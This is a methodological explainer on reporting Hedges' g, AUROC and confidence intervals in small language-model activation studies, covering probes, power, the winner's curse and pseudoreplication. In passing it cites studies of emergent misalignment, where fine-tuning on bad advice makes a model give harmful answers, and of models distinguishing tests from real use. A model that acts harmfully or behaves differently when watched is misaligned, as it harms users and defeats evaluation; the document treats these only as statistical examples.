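AUROC stops distinguishing large effects at the top of its scale. Once every A score exceeds every B score, it is 1.0, however large the gap is. Dadfar's two values of d, 8.87 and 4.27, would convert to AUROCs that both round to 1.00. Just below 1.0, a small difference in AUROC can correspond to a much larger difference in d. The probes of Basu and colleagues reached AUROCs between 0.954 and 0.982 at all 28 layers, which for normal scores corresponds to a d of 2.4 at the weakest layer and 3.0 at the strongest. In small studies, AUROC can also take only a limited set of values. With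 eight prompts per condition and no ties, the highest value below 1 is 63/64, or 0.984.

### Fixed scores and trained probes

An AUROC is easiest to interpret when the researchers fixed the score before they saw the labelled prompts. Examples of such scores are the response length in words and, as in the study by Heidari and colleagues, the projection onto a direction taken from other prompts. Chance is then 0.5, and the AUROC measures how well that one score separates the two classes.

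A trained probe is different, because training picks the combination of thousands of numbers that best separates the labels. When there are more numbers than prompts, the probe can usually separate even random labels perfectly on its training prompts. Its AUROC is therefore informative only on prompts left out of training, and even probes that do well on those often fail on prompts of a new kind.

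In the paper by Basu and colleagues, the 0.982 comes from a probe that separates hazardous from harmless patient messages. They trained it on four fifths of the 400 cases at a time, tested it on the remaining fifth, and reported the result from the best of 28 layers. The 0.814 comes from a simple direction, running from missed to caught hazards, which they describe computing from the same 144 hazards that it separates. If they held out none of these cases, chance alone could produce much of the separation, as with Sadasivan's attention heads. The √(2p/n) rule for random labels gives a d of 0.97 with about 34 independent coordinates of equal variance, and these activations have 3,584.

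The held-out 0.982 is much stronger evidence of a difference between the labelled cases, but a probe can use any difference, including where the cases came from. Physicians invented half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and 6% of those were hazards. A rule based only on which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. It is therefore more useful to compare 0.982 with 0.83, or to compare hazards with harmless cases within each half.

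The paper also subtracts the model's sensitivity of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98% and calls the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. Sensitivity (the true-positive rate) depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't, so the two percentages measure different things. The model's answers caught 45.1% of hazards and wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless cases. Treated as a yes-or-no score, these answers have an AUROC of 0.65, which is 33 points below the probe's. Part of the gap also came from the keyword search that classified the answers, since a refined version raised the model's sensitivity to 73%.

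### Choosing the direction afterwards

AUROC depends on which condition the researcher expects to score higher. Swapping the conditions turns 0.35 into 0.65. If researchers look at the data first and report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, the result can never fall below 0.5, and its average is above 0.5 even when the score has nothing to do with the condition:

| Prompts per condition | Average of the larger value, with no real difference |
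|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.53 |

*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* compares blood glucose in ten sedentary and ten active people. U is 35, and dividing it by the 100 possible pairs gives 0.35, which the article converts to a 65% probability that a sedentary person has the higher value. This is correct for the sample, but if nobody had predicted which group would be higher, 0.65 is barely above 0.61, the average that chance produces with ten people per group.

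Software can make this choice without the researcher noticing. By default, pROC sets the direction by comparing the two groups' medians. According to its help page, resampled or randomised data will then have an AUROC above 0.5 on average, so it is better to set the direction explicitly. Confidence intervals from resampling with an automatic direction are also too high when the true AUROC is near 0.5.

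Heidari and colleagues fixed the direction with their sixteen prompt pairs, so their results could fall below 0.5, and some did. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. With 100 prompts per condition, the standard deviation expected by chance is about 0.04, so 0.3 is too far below 0.5 to be plausibly due to chance. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. Reporting 0.7 instead would have made this model look like the others and hidden that prompts from an honesty benchmark scored as more like real use than messages from real users did, which is hard to reconcile with a general signal of being tested.

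The same symmetry affects a common control. Heidari and colleagues also tried random directions and found AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer. Every direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and their two AUROCs add up to 1, so the average has to be close to 0.5 even if individual directions could separate the prompts well. The spread of the individual AUROCs shows whether they do. The paper reports a narrow spread across ten random seeds, which supports its conclusion if each seed stands for one direction and not for the average of several.

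### An AUROC of 0.5007 from 11,216 pairs

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* shows the effect of a very large sample. The experimenters altered a model's activations on some runs, left them alone on matched runs, and asked the model each time whether its computation had changed. The 24 pairs mentioned earlier came from a trial of this method, while one of the main experiments has 11,216 pairs from two models.

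The paper measures discrimination mainly with d′, which converts the rate of "yes" answers in each condition to a position on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other. Here d′ is 0.0039, with a 95% interval from 0.0017 to 0.0062. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant by the usual standard. The AUROC is about 0.5007. The models reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't, or roughly 16 extra reports in 11,216 runs.

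To show that the effect is negligible, the paper uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a stated size. Here the data rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Even the sign of the estimate depends on how the experimenters treat answers their software couldn't read. The main analysis drops those pairs and gives a d′ of 0.0039. Counting the unreadable answers as "no" gives −0.122, a shift about 32 times the size of the original estimate, because altered runs produced more unreadable answers.

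When rates are close to 0 or 1, d′ can mislead in ways that AUROC does not. In a smaller experiment on sparse autoencoder features, the largest d′ was 0.232 over 192 pairs, while the corresponding AUROC was 0.5026. A single differing answer would produce both figures. Because d′ would be infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, the paper moves such rates inwards by half an observation. One "yes" in 192 altered runs and none in 192 unaltered runs then becomes a comparison of 1/192 with 1/384, and the z-scores of these two rates differ by 0.232.

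The same adjustment determines the paper's largest d′. A model trained to report alterations answered correctly on all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, for a d′ of 5.15. When every answer is correct, d′ depends only on the number of runs, so a perfect record would have given 3.92 with 20 runs of each kind and 6.58 with 1,000.

One other result is clearly above chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always denied that anything had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on unaltered ones. The AUROC is 0.647. The analysis tested whether confidence is higher when the answer is correct, and "no change" is correct only on unaltered runs, so the direction was not a free choice here. However, 0.647 is the largest AUROC among eight models, and it was not corrected for having looked at all eight.

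### Detectors of rare events

AUROC compares one prompt from each condition, so unlike a detector's usefulness, it does not depend on how common each condition is. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.982, its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both conditions, and its threshold catches 90% of hazards. It will wrongly flag about 4.6% of harmless messages.

| Share of messages that are hazards | Share of flagged messages that are hazards |
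|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 6% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The 6% in the middle row is the share of hazards among the real patient messages in Basu and colleagues' study. Qwen's own answers in that study show the same pattern. Two thirds of the invented cases were hazards, and 62 of the 84 cases that Qwen flagged were hazards. Among the real messages, only 3 of the 21 it flagged were hazards, although it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless messages (10% against 32%).

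Much of the area under a ROC curve also comes from thresholds that nobody would use to detect rare events, such as ones that flag half of all harmless messages. For monitoring, the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate is more informative. The hypothetical probe with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch 74% of hazards at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 45% at 0.1%. A study with twenty prompts per condition can't measure performance at either rate, because one false positive in twenty prompts is a rate of 5%.

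## How uncertain are these figures with ten or twenty prompts per condition?

With ten prompts per condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 2.0 for a Hedges' g of 1 and about 0.50 to 0.90 for an AUROC of 0.76. With twenty per condition, both intervals are about 30% narrower. These intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that the prompts are independent and that the researcher made only the comparison reported in the paper.

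### Intervals for Hedges' g

Most papers and software use a standard error close to the one in the 1981 paper by Hedges:

SE = √[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2m) ]

The first term comes from uncertainty about the gap between the means, and the second from uncertainty about the standard deviation that the gap is divided by. In the invented study with eight prompts per condition, g is 0.97 and m is 14, so the standard error is √(0.25 + 0.034), or 0.53. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −0.07 to 2.01. The effect is large by Cohen's labels, but the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as big.

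The formula is a large-sample approximation. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, compared seven published formulas for the variance of d. With 3 to 20 observations per group, the one used here underestimated the variance by 18% on average, which makes the standard error about 9% too small. The error matters less for g, because the small-sample correction shrinks the spread of the estimates as well as their average. In the invented study, the formula's result is 16% below the exact variance of d but only 6% below the exact variance of g.

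A more accurate interval uses the noncentral t distribution. If the true effect is zero, the t statistic follows the ordinary t distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Otherwise, it follows a shifted and slightly lopsided version whose shape depends on the size of the effect. Software can therefore search for the two true effects that would put the observed t at the edge of the highest or lowest 2.5% of results. In the invented study, t is 2.05. A true effect of −0.04 would produce a t that high or higher in only 2.5% of studies, and a true effect of 2.06 would produce one that low or lower in only 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 2.06.

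Both methods give similar results when the observed g is 1:

| Prompts per condition | Usual formula | Noncentral t | Width (noncentral t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.33 to 2.33 | −0.27 to 2.43 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.06 to 1.94 | 0.09 to 1.97 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 0.34 to 1.66 | 0.35 to 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.58 to 1.42 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 1.29 | 0.71 to 1.30 | 0.59 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau recommend the noncentral method for small samples and found no practical difference between the methods above 20 per group. Both methods assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two conditions, and neither corrects a standard deviation distorted by one odd prompt.

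The second term of the formula becomes the larger one when g is very large. For Dadfar's d of 4.27 with twenty prompts per condition, the noncentral t interval runs from about 3.1 to 5.4, which is wider than the interval for a d of 1 with ten prompts per condition. Dadfar's own interval reaches 6.51. The effect is clearly not zero, but twenty prompts per condition are too few to tell whether it is 3 or 5.

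Basu and colleagues report a d of 0.97 from 65 and 79 cases, nearly the same effect size as in the invented study. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.32, so this d is incompatible with zero if the direction was fixed in advance. The two effect sizes alone would not show that Basu and colleagues' result is much better supported than the invented study's.

Pairing can make the estimate of the raw gap far more precise. If the sixteen invented scores come from the eight matched pairs, the 95% interval for the gap of 1.5 points shrinks from (−0.07, 3.07) to (1.05, 1.95). The standardised effect remains imprecise because eight differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the d_z of 2.81 runs from about 1.2 to 4.4. A paired study with few prompts should therefore also report the interval for the raw gap.

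### Intervals for AUROC

The best-known standard error for AUROC comes from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. If A is the observed AUROC, then:

SE² = A(1 − A) × [1 + (n₁ − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n₂ − 1)A/(1 + A)] / (n₁n₂)

The formula needs only A and the two sample sizes, so readers can apply it to a published result, but it assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. In the invented study, A is 0.766 and the standard error is 0.123, which gives an interval from 0.53 to 1.01. The upper limit is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

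In 1988 DeLong and colleagues published a method that estimates the variance of the AUROC from the individual scores. For each A prompt, the researcher calculates the share of B prompts that it outscores, and for each B prompt, the share of A prompts that outscore it. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the A prompts' shares divided by the number of A prompts, plus the variance of the B prompts' shares divided by the number of B prompts. In the invented study, the shares run from 0.375 to 1 for the A prompts and from 0.25 to 1 for the B prompts. The standard error is 0.121, and the interval again runs from 0.53 to just above 1.

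Both intervals also exclude 0.5, although the Mann–Whitney test on the same scores gave p = 0.08. This happens because the intervals are symmetric around the estimate. When an estimate is near the top of the scale, the true value can be far below it but only slightly above it, so the interval should extend further down than up.

Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, evaluated several alternatives. One uses a formula close to Hanley and McNeil's, but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true AUROC instead of from the observed value. The interval consists of the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed AUROC. For the invented scores this gives 0.47 to 0.92, which agrees with the test. Calculating DeLong's interval on the log-odds scale and converting back gives the same two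 figures. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, designed intervals to match the result of the Mann–Whitney test, including exact versions for small samples. The function `wmwTest` in the R package `asht` computes them.

For an observed AUROC of 0.76, the value that corresponds to a d of 1 when scores are normal:

| Prompts per condition | Hanley–McNeil | Newcombe | Width (Newcombe) |
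|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 to 1.07 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.54 to 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.13 |

At these sample sizes, the choice of method affects how often a 95% interval contains the true AUROC. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated normally distributed scores and measured this rate, called coverage, for ten intervals. With twenty observations per group and a true AUROC of 0.9, the untransformed interval used by the statistics package SAS had 89% coverage. The log-odds version had coverage of up to 96% in small samples. Wilson's interval, a standard choice for ordinary percentages, was not a safe substitute because its coverage fell to 92% for lower AUROCs.

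Kottas and colleagues also offer a formula for readers who have only the AUROC and the total number of observations, n:

A ± [ 1.96 × √( A(1 − A)/(0.75n − 1) ) + 1/(2n) ]

For an AUROC of 0.76 and forty prompts in total, this method gives a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.93. It suits groups of equal size, and its coverage dropped to 78% when one group was nine times as large as the other.

In these formulas, n is the number of prompts used to compute the AUROC, which for a trained probe is the number in the test set. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, trained probes to predict from activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each combination of model and benchmark has 200 questions, but 60% are used to train the probe and 20% to tune it, so the reported AUROC is computed on the remaining 40. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models answered about a third of questions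 correctly, so the test set would contain about 14 right answers and 26 wrong ones. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.70 would then have an interval from 0.52 to 0.88.

A confidence interval computed from the test set also treats the trained probe as fixed, although a different training set would have produced a different probe. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured the consequences in simulated activations while developing a test for whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. A bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe gave false positives in up to 9% of runs. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe each time reduced this to 2%. In real models, one p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction he had estimated from data. Braun's statistic is a pattern of probe accuracy across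 layers, not an AUROC, so the percentages do not transfer, but any step fitted to a few dozen prompts adds uncertainty that the simple formulas omit.

### When every A prompt beats every B prompt

Small studies often produce an AUROC of exactly 1, and the usual methods then give an interval of zero width. When every A prompt outscores every B prompt, all the shares in DeLong's method equal 1, so their variance is zero. The bootstrap recomputes the AUROC on samples drawn, with repeats, from the observed prompts. If the two conditions do not overlap, their resamples cannot overlap either, so every recomputed AUROC is 1. In Hanley and McNeil's formula, every term is multiplied by 1 − AUROC, which is zero. The manual page for the R package pROC (Debian's *ci.Rd*) calls the zero-width interval misleading, and pROC prints a warning.

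Perfect separation is good evidence against pure chance, even with five prompts per condition. Ten scores can be divided equally between conditions A and B in 252 ways. If the conditions do not differ, each way is equally likely, and only one gives A the five highest scores. The probability of perfect separation by chance is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004, if the researcher stated the direction beforehand, and 2/252, or about 0.008, if either direction counts.

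The size of the true AUROC remains much less certain. Newcombe's method still gives a lower limit when the observed AUROC is 1. Another lower limit holds whatever the distribution of the scores. If each prompt from condition A is paired at random with one from condition B, perfect separation requires the A prompt to score higher in all n pairs. The probability of that is at most the true AUROC raised to the power n. Setting this bound equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/n).

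| Prompts per condition | Chance of perfect separation if the conditions do not differ | Lower limit, Newcombe | Lower limit for scores of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1 in 138 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The 0.48 in the first row is compatible with a p-value of 0.004 because the p-value tests whether the two conditions are identical, while the 0.48 concerns the size of the true AUROC. Suppose that half of all A prompts score above every B prompt and the other half score below every B prompt. The true AUROC is then 0.5, but in one study out of 32, on average, all five A prompts would come from the upper half and the observed AUROC would be 1. The p-value in that study would correctly be evidence that the conditions differ, but the AUROC of 1 would greatly overstate the chance that the next A prompt scores above a B prompt.

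A paper that reports perfect separation should therefore give the number of prompts, the p-value and one of these lower limits instead of "1.00 (1.00 to 1.00)". The raw gap between the lowest A score and the highest B score is also useful, because it shows whether a slightly different prompt could have made the scores overlap.

### Advice written for benchmarks

Recent guidance on small samples in language-model research mostly concerns benchmarks, where the result is a percentage of correct answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. He recommends reporting the standard error with every average and using 1.96 standard errors on either side as the 95% interval. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. He justifies this approach by the central limit theorem, which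 states that the average of many independent values is approximately normal. His examples use benchmarks of 164 to 9,622 questions, mostly with invented scores.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this advice fails below a few hundred questions. They simulated right and wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with a known true accuracy, and counted how often the intervals contained it. The nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of cases at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the standard interval has zero width, as it does with an AUROC of 1. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one performed well at every size.

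Neither paper tested Hedges' g or AUROC, and the warning applies more strongly to AUROC. Hedges' g uses averages of continuous scores, which behave better than percentages near 0 or 100. If scores are normal with equal spread, a 95% interval for the gap between two means that uses 1.96 has 93% coverage with eight prompts per condition and 91% with five. Replacing 1.96 with the proper value from the t distribution (2.14 and 2.31, respectively) restores coverage to 95%. The 89% found by Kottas and colleagues shows that the problem for AUROC is as serious as Bowyer and colleagues describe. Bootstrap intervals call for caution with g too, because Bowyer and colleagues found them too narrow for the F1 score, which like g is not a simple average, and because ten prompts contain few of the unusual scores that a larger sample would include.

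### Power and the winner's curse

The power of a study is the probability that it will give p < 0.05 if there is a true effect of a given size. For a two-sided t test:

| Prompts per condition | Smallest g with p < 0.05 | Power, true effect 0.3 | Power, true effect 0.5 | Power, true effect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.32 | 7% | 11% | 29% |
| 8 | 1.01 | 9% | 15% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% | 19% | 56% |
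| 20 | 0.63 | 15% | 34% | 87% |
| 50 | 0.39 | 32% | 70% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 56% | 94% | over 99% |

Low power makes real effects easier to miss, and it also distorts the effects that researchers do find. With eight prompts per condition, g has to exceed 1.01 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction is more than three times the true effect, and the average of these results is about 1.3, more than four times the true effect. About 7% of the significant results point in the wrong direction. The small-sample correction in g does not remove this overstatement, known as the winner's curse, because g is unbiased only across all studies, including unreported ones.

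*Power failure*, published in 2013 by Katherine Button and colleagues, brought the problem to wide attention and estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at about 21%. The following year, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed in *Beyond Power Calculations* that researchers also calculate the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign and the average factor by which it exaggerates the true effect. Both calculations require a guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study. Using the observed effect would be circular, because that effect is what is in doubt. In the invented study, it would suggest a power of nearly 50%.

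No comparable estimate of typical power seems to exist for activation studies. True effects there may well be larger than in neuroscience, since two sets of prompts can differ as obviously as French and English. The winner's curse is weak when the true effect is far above the significance threshold. With twenty prompts per condition and a true effect of 2, almost every study is significant, so selecting the significant ones introduces little bias. The curse is strong for subtle properties, such as whether a model distinguishes a test from real use when the wording is nearly identical. It also applies when studies are selected by effect size instead of p-value. A researcher who follows up only pilots with a d above 0.8 will usually see the effect shrink, even if the model and the prompts stay the same. Choosing the best of many layers adds more selection bias.

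### Shrinking an estimate

If large effects are rare among comparisons of this kind, a large g from a small study is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Shrinkage makes the adjustment explicit. Suppose that true effects in similar comparisons vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ. The best estimate is then

g × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

With τ = 0.5, the invented g of 0.97 shrinks to 0.45, with a 95% range from −0.26 to 1.17. With τ = 1, it shrinks only to 0.75. The same g from 50 prompts per condition would shrink only to 0.82 with τ = 0.5, because its standard error is much smaller.

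The result depends on τ, and there is no agreed value for activations. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this choice by treating all accuracies as equally plausible beforehand, and they warn that a stronger prior assumption can be arbitrary and can bias the answer. Researchers could estimate a defensible τ by computing g in the same model for several dozen other contrasts between prompt conditions that nobody selected for their results. Without such data, it is better to report the ordinary g alongside shrunken estimates for two or three values of τ than to replace it.

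### Choosing the number of prompts

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which takes 17 prompts per condition if the true effect is 1, 64 if it is 0.5 and 176 if it is 0.3. A study of that size will probably detect a difference, but it may not measure it precisely. With 17 prompts per condition and a g of 1, the interval still runs from about 0.3 to 1.7.

If the size of the effect matters, the researcher can choose the margin first. For an interval of g ± w, the number of prompts per condition is roughly

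n = (7.7 + 0.96g²) / w²

Estimating a g of about 1 to within ±0.5 takes 35 prompts per condition, ±0.3 takes 97, and ±0.2 takes 217. Estimating an AUROC near 0.76 to within ±0.1 takes about 45 per condition, and ±0.05 takes about 176. Few of the studies described so far use close to the larger numbers of prompts. Someone who can write only twenty good prompts per condition should plan to report the direction of the effect and its rough size.

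Miller calculates that, when question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging six answers per question reduces the variance of a benchmark score by five ninths. Averaging more answers can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs of each prompt raises the true effect for g, but the width of the interval still depends on the number of prompts.

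These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), the standard deviation of a model's score on 100 mathematics problems rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points when the problems were drawn from ten templates instead of 100 templates.

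## What counts as one observation?

The ten templates in Qiu's study made the score less certain because a model tends to solve or miss problems from the same template together. Each additional problem from a template therefore adds little new information. Activation studies also contain many groups of related scores, so researchers have to choose the unit of analysis before they calculate Hedges' g or AUROC. A wrong choice usually makes the confidence interval too narrow and can also change the effect size.

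### Scores that share a source

Two scores from the same condition are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. Scores from tokens in the same prompt are not independent because the tokens' activations all depend on the same text, so an unusual topic or tone can shift them together.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also not independent observations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make its answers harmful on unrelated topics. After this training, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were harmful, but the answers came from only 83 prompts. Nadaf counted each prompt as one unit and reported a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

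Paraphrases or translations of the same prompt share a meaning, so they are not independent observations. Miller analysed a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A standard error that accounts for the shared problems was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 items carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. Prompts from one template differ only in the words that fill its gaps, so any quirk of the template affects all of them.

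Pairwise distances are also related, but this is harder to notice. Eight texts have 28 distances between them, and each text is part of seven, so one odd text can distort a quarter of the data. One published comparison treats 84 distances among 15 documents as independent. AUROC is also computed from pairs, 64 of them in the invented study. Treating these pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.053, while Hanley and McNeil's formula, which accounts for the shared prompts, gives 0.123.

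### Pseudoreplication in lakes and in language

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gave this mistake its name. In one of its examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake by putting eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. The researcher finds a significant difference, but this shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The bags are repeated measurements of each spot, so the independent units are the locations. Spreading the eight bags at each depth over eight locations would have solved the problem.

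Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. He says the error lies in how the design and analysis are combined, since the same data can support a narrower claim about the two places sampled.

Psychologists have found this problem in studies of words. In 1973 Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few chosen words and draw conclusions about a whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it, which Clark took from Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at typing nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds that they type the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be significant, and both would recur if new participants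 typed the same words, because they reflect the particular words on each list. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests allowing for variation only between people, or only between words, could have at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 lists per condition. With lists of 20 items, it was right 48% of the time with one wording of the question and 76% with another. With the first wording, replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 30%. The usual 95% margin of error for 500 trials is about four percentage points here, but it covers only variation between lists, so a researcher who tried one wording could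 not tell how much the wording mattered.

### The design effect

A group of scores with a common source is called a cluster. If every cluster has m scores, and any two scores in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ is also the share of the variance within a condition that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and each score counts as one observation. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and each cluster counts as one observation.

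Suppose each score in the invented study is the average of 50 tokens and ρ is 0.5. Each condition has 8 × 50 = 400 tokens. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 400 tokens estimate the condition's average about as precisely as 400/25.5, or about 16, independent tokens would. Longer prompts would barely help, because with eight prompts and this ρ the effective number of tokens cannot exceed 8/0.5 = 16.

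Calculating d over tokens instead of prompts leaves the gap at 1.5 points but raises the standard deviation from 1.46 to about 2.0, because tokens also vary within a prompt. This lowers d from 1.02 to about 0.75. If the researcher also treats the tokens as independent, the 95% interval is 0.61 to 0.90, and the p-value drops from 0.06 to less than one in a billion. Treating prompts as the independent unit gives the same token-based d an interval of about −0.03 to 1.5, more than five times as wide.

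The size of both distortions depends on ρ. The following figures are for eight prompts of 50 tokens per condition:

| ρ | Design effect | Independent tokens worth as much as the 400 | d over prompts divided by d over tokens | False positives at p < 0.05 if tokens count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 268 | 5.8 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 68 | 2.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 16 | 1.4 | 70% |
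| 0.9 | 45.1 | 9 | 1.05 | 78% |

A low ρ is still a problem when clusters are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's judgments, found a ρ of 0.066 for scores from the same item. With 50 scores per item, this ρ would give a design effect of 4.2.

Averaging over tokens raises d, as averaging over replies does. The prompt-level d describes how well whole prompts separate, while the token-level d describes how well a detector could do from a single token. Both are valid effect sizes, but readers can't compare two papers' values without knowing which one each paper used.

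### Averaging, permuting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each prompt and analyse one number per prompt. If several prompts share a template, the researcher then averages the prompt means to get one number per template. The ordinary formulas then apply, with n equal to the number of final averages. If scores are roughly normal, this works with as few as two clusters (prompts or templates) per condition, although the intervals are very wide with fewer than about ten. If all prompts have the same number of tokens, more elaborate methods give the same gap between conditions and have no advantage for a simple comparison.

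*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) is a rare activation study that reports Hedges' g by name. It follows the geometric structure of activations while models are trained to be helpful, harmless or both. To see how much their measures varied, the researchers drew 64 subsamples of 160 prompts from the same 250, so any two subsamples shared about 102 prompts. Treating the subsamples as independent greatly inflated the statistical significance, so they averaged all 64 into one set of values before testing.

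A permutation test shuffles the condition labels many times and counts how often the shuffled gap between conditions is at least as large as the real one. The labels have to be shuffled in the same units the researcher assigned to conditions. If each template belongs to one condition, all its prompts change label together. If each template has a version in both conditions, the labels swap within the template. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses the second approach for attention heads, shuffling labels only within a layer because heads in the same layer share inputs.

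The number of clusters limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. Three templates per condition allow only 20 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.1. With four per condition, the minimum is 0.03. A matched design needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05, because five pairs have only 32 possible patterns of swaps and a minimum p-value of 0.06.

Malhotra and colleagues ran into this limit when testing whether the three training objectives lead to different internal changes. For that question, each trained model is one observation. With one model per objective, every relabelling gives the same result, so no test is possible. They therefore repeated the early part of training with three random seeds per objective, which gave nine trained versions of each model. Nine versions can be divided into three labelled groups of three in 1,680 ways, and they give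 the smallest possible p-value as 1/1,681. However, their statistic stays the same if two groups swap names, so only 280 of the divisions differ and the minimum is about 0.004. The p-values were between 0.92 and 0.998, so the test found no difference between objectives early in training. They also report differences later in training, with a g of around 1 to 2 for a few measures, but these appear to rest on one trained model per objective and could reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

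The cluster bootstrap resamples whole prompts or templates, keeping all the scores from each. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, resampled whole medical consultations because each one supplied many facts to check. When clusters are nested, the resampling can be nested too. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) resamples models, then datasets within each model, then pairs of examples within each dataset. The intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. For normally distributed scores, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for the gap contains the true gap about 88% of the time with five clusters per condition, 91% with eight and 94% with twenty.

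### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

Clustered standard errors use all the individual scores but allow for correlation within clusters. For one condition, the researcher adds up each cluster's deviations from the condition's average, squares these sums and adds the squares. The researcher then takes the square root of the total and divides it by the number of scores to get the standard error. The standard error of the difference between the two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

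The correction can triple the standard error, as Miller found on a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. But the method needs many clusters. In the invented study, it gives a standard error of 0.685 for the gap, compared with 0.732 from the t test on prompt averages. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 0.16 to 2.84, which wrongly appears to rule out zero. The t test's interval, −0.07 to 3.07, includes zero.

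Common rules of thumb put the minimum at 20 to 50 clusters in total. Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that intervals can be too narrow even with many clusters. MacKinnon (2025) says in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that no fixed number is known to be enough, because other features of the data also matter, such as very unequal cluster sizes. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation for benchmark scores, but it can't make up for having too few clusters.

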